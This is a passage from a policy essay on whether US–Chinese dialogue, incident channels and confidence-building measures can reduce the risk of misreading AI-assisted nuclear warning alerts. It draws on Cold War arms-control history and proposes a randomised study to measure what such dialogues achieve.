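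The planned military memorandum could close part of this gap. At the September summit, the two armed forces agreed to finish a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. By mid-November the negotiators had not finished. Sources told the *South China Morning Post* that disagreements within the American administration were slowing them down, as relayed in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026). The two sides were trying to agree before Shenzhen, but Bessent's account of the summit does not mention a signing. No public description of the draft refers to software, so even a signed memorandum might cover only ships, aircraft and telephone calls.

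### Borrowing from the maritime talks

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they need an emergency line. The two navies already have something like this under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, through which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They held their 2026 session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while the two countries' presidents were in Shenzhen. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they reviewed how both sides had carried out their rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and aircraft, and exchanged ideas for the next year's agenda.

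The review is the useful part. A standing AI group could meet on a fixed date each year to go through the past year's alerts and unexplained movements, and each side would say whether software had contributed. After several years, both would have a better idea of how often the other's tools go wrong. In the example of state A and state B, B's reading of the alert depended on that error rate.

Failures of warning programs leave less shared evidence than incidents between ships. When two destroyers nearly collide, both crews see it and have recordings. Only the owner sees a warning program fail, unless the failure leads to visible action. A review would therefore work best if each side began with what it had observed, such as bombers leaving their base, and then asked for an explanation. This approach would miss failures that an officer caught in time, which may be the most instructive.

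Other proposals from 2026 are more modest. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for designated communication protocols, which specify in advance who contacts whom and how. Xiao would add joint discussions of how to evaluate and test AI models. Gilad Abiri, in the Caixin commentary, points out that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and wants the next talks to settle what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would help with commercial models but not with military software, which is not released to the public.

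Maritime talks have also proved easy to interrupt. In August 2022 China cancelled that year's meetings under the agreement because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until April 2024. The channel was closed when tension was unusually high and both navies needed it most. A new mechanism would face the same risk. The states that set it up could at least agree to keep technical contacts open when political ones stop, although China has used such suspensions as a form of protest and may not want to give them up.

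### The Shenzhen declaration and the absent states

On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply. Trump also said that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI, but this was not reported as part of the declaration.

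The declaration so far offers little more than an opening to discuss decision-support tools. It does bring in Russia, which is not part of the US–Chinese AI dialogue and has said it would rather discuss AI in nuclear command among nuclear-armed states. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. If these contacts lead to a real dialogue on nuclear risk, warning software would be a suitable topic.

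| Forum | Nuclear-armed states taking part | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | United States, China (private experts) | definitions and views |
| Five-power glossary | United States, China, Russia, Britain, France | agreed definitions |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | United States, China | views on risk; notices of incidents, once it works |
| Military crisis and maritime talks | United States, China | ways to communicate; reviews of encounters |
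| Dialogue promised in Shenzhen | United States, China, Russia | not yet settled |

Britain and France take part only in the glossary. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea take part in none of these forums. Sun suggests that Washington and Beijing should encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt their principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which would still leave out the other four nuclear-armed states.

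The gap is most serious in South Asia, where warning times are shortest. Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as India's BrahMos and has no provision for telling the other side that a warning program has made a mistake.

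## Whether dialogue changes how states read each other

Glossaries, exercises and incident channels reduce danger only if talking can change how one government interprets another's behaviour. The case for dialogue rests on four premises: misreading causes danger in addition to the underlying dispute; some misreading comes from ignorance that better information would correct; talks can convey that information in a form the other side has reason to believe; and the information reaches the people who would decide in a crisis. If any of these is false, the argument fails, so even a friendly, long-running dialogue may not reduce the danger.

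### Misreading and conflicting interests

Before the 2003 Iraq war, senior American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of international inspectors as a sign that it had weapons to hide, with disastrous results. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives a better explanation, which is that inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's personal security. Most of the obstruction took place at his palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes but also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A ruler without weapons had nearly as much reason to keep inspectors out of his home as one with a hidden arsenal,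 so the obstruction was weak evidence of an arsenal.

But the misreading explains only part of the conflict. Each side was right about one of the other's aims, since Washington did want to overthrow Saddam and he did still want the weapons. Even a perfectly informed American official, who knew that the palaces held no weapons, would have faced a hostile government that planned to rearm.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia are working against the stability that the United States wants to preserve. If that is right, the governments may understand each other quite well but want different things, and learning about each other's strategic culture would not settle disputes such as who governs Taiwan.

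The objection is a good reason not to expect talks to end a rivalry, but it doesn't make them useless. Two governments can disagree about Taiwan and both want to avoid a nuclear war over a mislabelled satellite launch. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed an agreement on preventing naval incidents in 1972, while American forces were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam. Arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks.

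Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as notifications, meant to prevent misjudgement. They require less of states than arms control does. Lonergan points out that the American–Chinese AI dialogue would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power between them.

Conflicting interests are a bigger obstacle when one state benefits from the other's uncertainty. A weaker state may want its rival to worry about accidents, because worry makes the rival cautious. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, warns that some countries may resist such measures because they expect to lose more than others.

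### How scientists argued about missile defence

Information may not correct misreadings, since officials often keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence. The best-known case of rivals changing their minds through dialogue concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Both superpowers were developing ABMs in the early 1960s, and many Soviet officials thought it obvious that a country should defend itself.

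American scientists objected that defences would speed up the arms race, because the cheapest response to a defence is to build more warheads. They also argued that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the weaker retaliation of a country that had just suffered one, which gives both sides a reason to strike first.

The scientists met their Soviet counterparts at the Pugwash conferences, private gatherings on nuclear danger that began in 1957. At the January 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that the Americans also proposed a treaty to limit anti-ballistic missiles in conversations that year, and that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped to persuade their government.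 In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) argues that the large conferences were not enough and gives much of the credit to a smaller Soviet–American study group, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side until 1975.

The United States took years to persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the case against them to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily rejected it. Official talks opened in 1969. Nazarkin (2021) recounts that the two sides needed a year and a half to agree, in May 1971, to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defences. They signed the ABM Treaty in 1972.

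Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the treaty to a theory of arms control developed by a community of American experts. The US government made the theory the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. In this account, the Americans persuaded the Soviets more than the two sides discovered the idea together. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* also concludes that the West influenced the East more than the reverse.

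The direct evidence from Moscow is limited. Millionshchikov wrote in 1972 that governments had used Pugwash proposals in working out the ABM Treaty and several other agreements. But ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, notes that he was also trying to justify continued government support for his group.

Adler lists other reasons Soviet leaders had to sign: they thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted the United States to accept them as equals, hoped for better relations with the West and needed money for the civilian economy. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the treaty's supporters served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so an American official could back it without accepting the scientists' theory.

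Coe and Vaynman emphasise monitoring instead. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, and in their view similar talks later succeeded because satellites let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. The timing fits Adler's account equally well, since the scientists were making their case during the same years. Satellites explain how each government could check a limit, but not why Moscow came to want one on defences.

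The American scientists probably did change the minds of their Soviet colleagues, and the change lasted. After President Reagan announced a new missile-defence programme in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues, recalling the arguments of the 1960s and asking whether the Americans had since changed their minds, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev’s Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* reports that the same committee, in its studies, advised Moscow not to copy the programme. It is much less certain that the scientists were decisive with the leaders of 1972, who could have repeated the American theory to get a treaty they already wanted.

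The case was also unusually favourable to dialogue. The argument depended on physics and cost, so Soviet scientists could check it without trusting the Americans, and some of the people it convinced had access to the leadership.

### Nuclear learning in China

Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University, hopes in *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that China's ideas about arms control can change too. Wu traces these ideas to China's history as the weaker party. China decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. Test bans then looked to China like a way for the superpowers, having finished their own testing, to stop other countries from testing. When China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Chinese officials came to regard arms control as a tool for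 holding their country back, and put secrecy and stronger forces ahead of reassurance.

If Wu is right, Americans who take Chinese secrecy as a sign of aggressive plans may be misreading a habit China formed when it was weak. Dialogue can correct that kind of misunderstanding. Wu thinks China should now learn, from both its own experience and the Cold War, to see risk reduction as a shared interest. Dialogues help indirectly, by training specialists and discouraging worst-case assumptions.

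But Wu thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept this shared interest until they believe their forces could survive a first strike, and asks Washington to show restraint and accept that each country is vulnerable to the other. New submarines and silos may therefore change Chinese thinking more than dialogue does. If China became more open in the 2030s, it would be hard to tell whether the new forces or the dialogue had caused the change.

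China's official wording has changed little so far. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that China's November 2025 white paper reaffirmed long-standing policy and gave only a limited explanation of the nuclear build-up. This is evidence against rapid learning by the government, but it is not much evidence about what individual strategists now think.

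### Reasons to misrepresent a tool

Chinese and American experts cannot check a rival's statements about its secret warning software, whereas Soviet physicists could check a calculation about decoys. Each side also has reasons to mislead the other. An attacker wants its warning tools to look poor, as in the earlier example of state A's alert, while a state that fears a surprise attack wants its tools to look excellent.

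These incentives partly offset each other. A government that boasts of nearly perfect software can't easily blame a later alert on that software, and one that admits to frequent errors weakens its claim that it would see an attack coming. Over years of dialogue, each side can also compare what the other said with what it did. This makes lying riskier, but a state that is planning a war may accept that risk.

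Honesty alone is not enough to convince another state. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq truthfully denied having banned weapons, but a government that had them would have said the same. Full access for inspectors would have been far more convincing, but Saddam Hussein thought that granting it might get him killed.

### What openness exposes

Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is so rare. Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Reduced to its simplest form, the monitored state keeps its promise if

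p × L ≥ G

where p is the chance that monitoring catches it cheating, L is what it would lose if caught and G is what it could gain by cheating. More access raises p. But more access also tells the monitoring state more about the other's weaknesses, and beyond some point the monitored state is safer without a deal. If the access needed to deter cheating lies beyond that point, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would save money by disarming.

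Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could see them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

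Better design can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. The two sides agreed on narrower access in 1987. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

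Military software is harder to monitor from outside than a battleship, because satellite images can't show a program's false-alarm rate. AI may help states monitor weapons, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the same information can give the monitoring side a military advantage. This danger is acute for a warning program, because an enemy who learns which decoy fools it can use that decoy.

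Secrecy also delays rules. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised 2026) argues that states hide new technology to prevent copying, which also hides how far each side has got. By the time the leading state discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Only a state that expects to lose its lead soon has much reason to accept limits early. This makes it hard to ban a tool in advance, but it matters less for talks about misreading, because a tool has no record of errors to discuss until someone uses it.

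Such talks also need less information than a treaty does, since a rival can interpret an alert without seeing the program itself.

| What a state could disclose | Help to a rival reading an alert | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of false alarms from decades ago | some, if procedures have not changed much | little |
| How many independent sensors must confirm an attack | a lot | some, since it shows how many to deceive |
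| Inputs that make the program fail | little | a great deal |
| Methods for testing commercial models | some | little |

The United States has already released old figures on its missile warning conferences. Methods for testing commercial models are another promising subject, because American and Chinese engineers can discuss them without describing any secret system. Both teams could feed corrupted data to the same publicly available model and compare how often it failed. Each could check the other's result independently, which was also the strength of the scientists' case against missile defence.

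Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that states want to curb military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A standard for testing commercial systems avoids this difficulty because it limits neither civilian nor military use. However, a good score for a chatbot does not show the error rate of a program that sorts infrared signals. The talks could teach each side what a competent test looks like and which faults to ask about, but they could not establish that the other side's air force had run the test.

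### Whether experts reach the armed forces

People in unofficial talks may not know what their armed forces think, and what they learn may never reach those forces. Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, gives an unusually clear account of one Track 2 meeting, in July 2025. Chinese participants said that people in China now considered the existing arsenal too small even for "minimum deterrence". An American who had assumed that "minimum" meant a fixed, low number would have learned that it did not. American participants conceded that Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, could be destabilising, but said it was unlikely to work before President Trump left office.

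Afterwards, the Americans briefed their embassy in Beijing and two State Department offices. Peach does not mention a briefing for the Pentagon or describe what the Chinese participants reported to their own government. The information therefore reached American diplomats, but perhaps not the officers who would interpret a Chinese alert.

Wu reports that Track 1.5 talks let officers of China's Rocket Force observe international nuclear discussions and build the expertise and confidence they would need for official talks. The Pentagon stopped supporting the Track 1.5 dialogues in 2019 because official talks were making no progress. If Wu is right about their value, this was a mistake, because the officers were learning even while official talks were stalled. But nobody has published evidence that the officers later acted differently.

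Official messages can also fail to reach the people who need them. Norway gave Moscow and other governments advance notice of the scientific rocket launch that set off the Russian false alarm of January 1995. The notice was accurate and Moscow had no reason to doubt it, but nobody passed it on to the radar crews.

### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

Communication between the United States and China has repeatedly failed during crises. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from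 US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

China probably had different reasons for not answering in 2001 and 2023. In 2001, officials may have been waiting for their leaders to agree on what to say, and a standing rule about who can answer the phone might help in such cases. In 2023, China deliberately refused to talk. Its defence ministry said the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for talks, so a more reliable line would have made no difference. Some Chinese specialists also worry that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast by making them seem safer.

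Dialogue can still help American officials interpret unanswered calls. If China often refuses calls in crises when it has no plans to attack, an unanswered call is very weak evidence that it is about to attack. An American official who knows this history is less likely to treat the silence as a sign of war. China could also help by explaining in advance who must approve a reply.

Some calls between American and Chinese commanders do get through. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, after American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. Milley later told the Senate that he had wanted to make clear that President Trump did not intend to attack. Nobody can know whether the call prevented anything, but the misreading worried American commanders enough for them to correct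 it directly.

### Cold War rules for exercises and ships

The Cold War's confidence-building measures often changed behaviour without requiring either side to trust the other. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states promised 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The promise was weak, and in 1981 the Soviet Union announced a large exercise during the crisis in Poland without giving all the details the rules required. The rules also did not cover exercises like Able Archer, which moved few troops.

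The Stockholm agreement of 1986 extended the notice for military exercises to 42 days, lowered the usual threshold to 13,000 troops and let states demand inspections at short notice. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise the following year. An inspection is much better evidence than an announcement, because a state using an exercise to hide an attack would have good reason to keep foreign officers away.

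The 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set up yearly meetings to review incidents. American officers reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards. But the agreement did not settle underlying disputes, and in 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about rights of passage.

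It is hard to say how much these measures reduced the risk of war. The Stockholm rules took effect as Mikhail Gorbachev was improving relations with the West, and better relations would have made exercises less frightening anyway. But unlike a general promise of restraint, the measures gave officers specific things to do and look for.

### Which differences talking can reduce

Differences over the meaning of words are the easiest to reduce, because each side can explain its usage without giving up much. However, Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that attempts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technology, and that some flexible wording helps people agree. Such wording may be necessary in a rule that has to cover future software, but not in a warning officer's report of "high confidence", which the reader has only minutes to interpret.

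States can also use talks to learn about each other's procedures, such as who checks an alert and what happens when two sensors disagree. Error rates are harder to learn this way, because a state may not know how often its own tool would err in a real crisis and has reasons to hide what it does know.

Beliefs about intent are even harder to change, because they depend more on actions that require a sacrifice, such as accepting an inspection, than on what delegates say. Action thresholds are probably the hardest to change through dialogue, since they depend on geography and on which forces would survive an attack. Two states can learn each other's thresholds, but a leader who expects to lose most of the country's missiles will not be persuaded to wait by advice from foreign academics.

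Dialogue can change official wording, beliefs or behaviour, and one can change without another. States can sign a joint statement without changing their beliefs. Soviet physicists probably changed their beliefs in the 1960s without any statement, and navies that still distrust each other follow rules to avoid collisions. Governments tend to present new wording as success because it is the easiest of these changes to see.

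### How to measure the effect of a dialogue

Researchers could measure these changes separately. Suppose 40 American and 40 Chinese officers, officials and advisers agree to take part. The organisers draw lots within each country, so that half join a dialogue this year and half wait until next year. Everyone takes a private test before the dialogue, a week after it and a year later, with new fictional scenarios each time.

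| Possible change | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Meaning of words | ask what probability "high confidence" implies |
| Belief about a tool | compare estimates of an attack before and after a fictional alert |
| Belief about intent | state the tool's error rate, then ask whether a rival's alert is deliberate |
| Action threshold | ask how probable an attack must be before they would disperse bombers |
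| Knowledge of the other side | have each group predict the other's answers |
| Behaviour | run a surprise exercise months later and record who calls, waits or raises the alert |

The predictions matter most because they show how accurately each side reads the other. Suppose the Americans' predictions of how many Chinese participants would act are off by an average of 30 percentage points before the dialogue. Afterwards, the average error falls to 15 points among the Americans who took part and to 25 among those still waiting. The waiting group improved by 5 points without dialogue, perhaps from practice or the news, so the dialogue accounts for about 10 points of the first group's 15-point improvement.

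With only 20 Americans in each group, that result would be barely convincing. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 9 points. People who attend the same meeting also influence one another, which makes the result less certain. Researchers would need to combine results from several dialogues. In Canfil's study of legal wording, trained legal professionals spent some 10,000 hours under randomly varied conditions, which suggests that experts will accept demanding trials.

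The hardest part would be recruiting serving officers and getting honest answers from them. Their governments could keep individual answers secret and release only averages, though a military that regards its action threshold as sensitive might refuse to release even the averages. The officers would also know that the crisis was imaginary.

To test the delivery of information without revealing anyone's opinions, governments could send each other an agreed practice notice on an unannounced day and record how long it took to reach the officer on watch. A test like this before January 1995 might have shown Moscow that its radar crews were not receiving notices of foreign launches.
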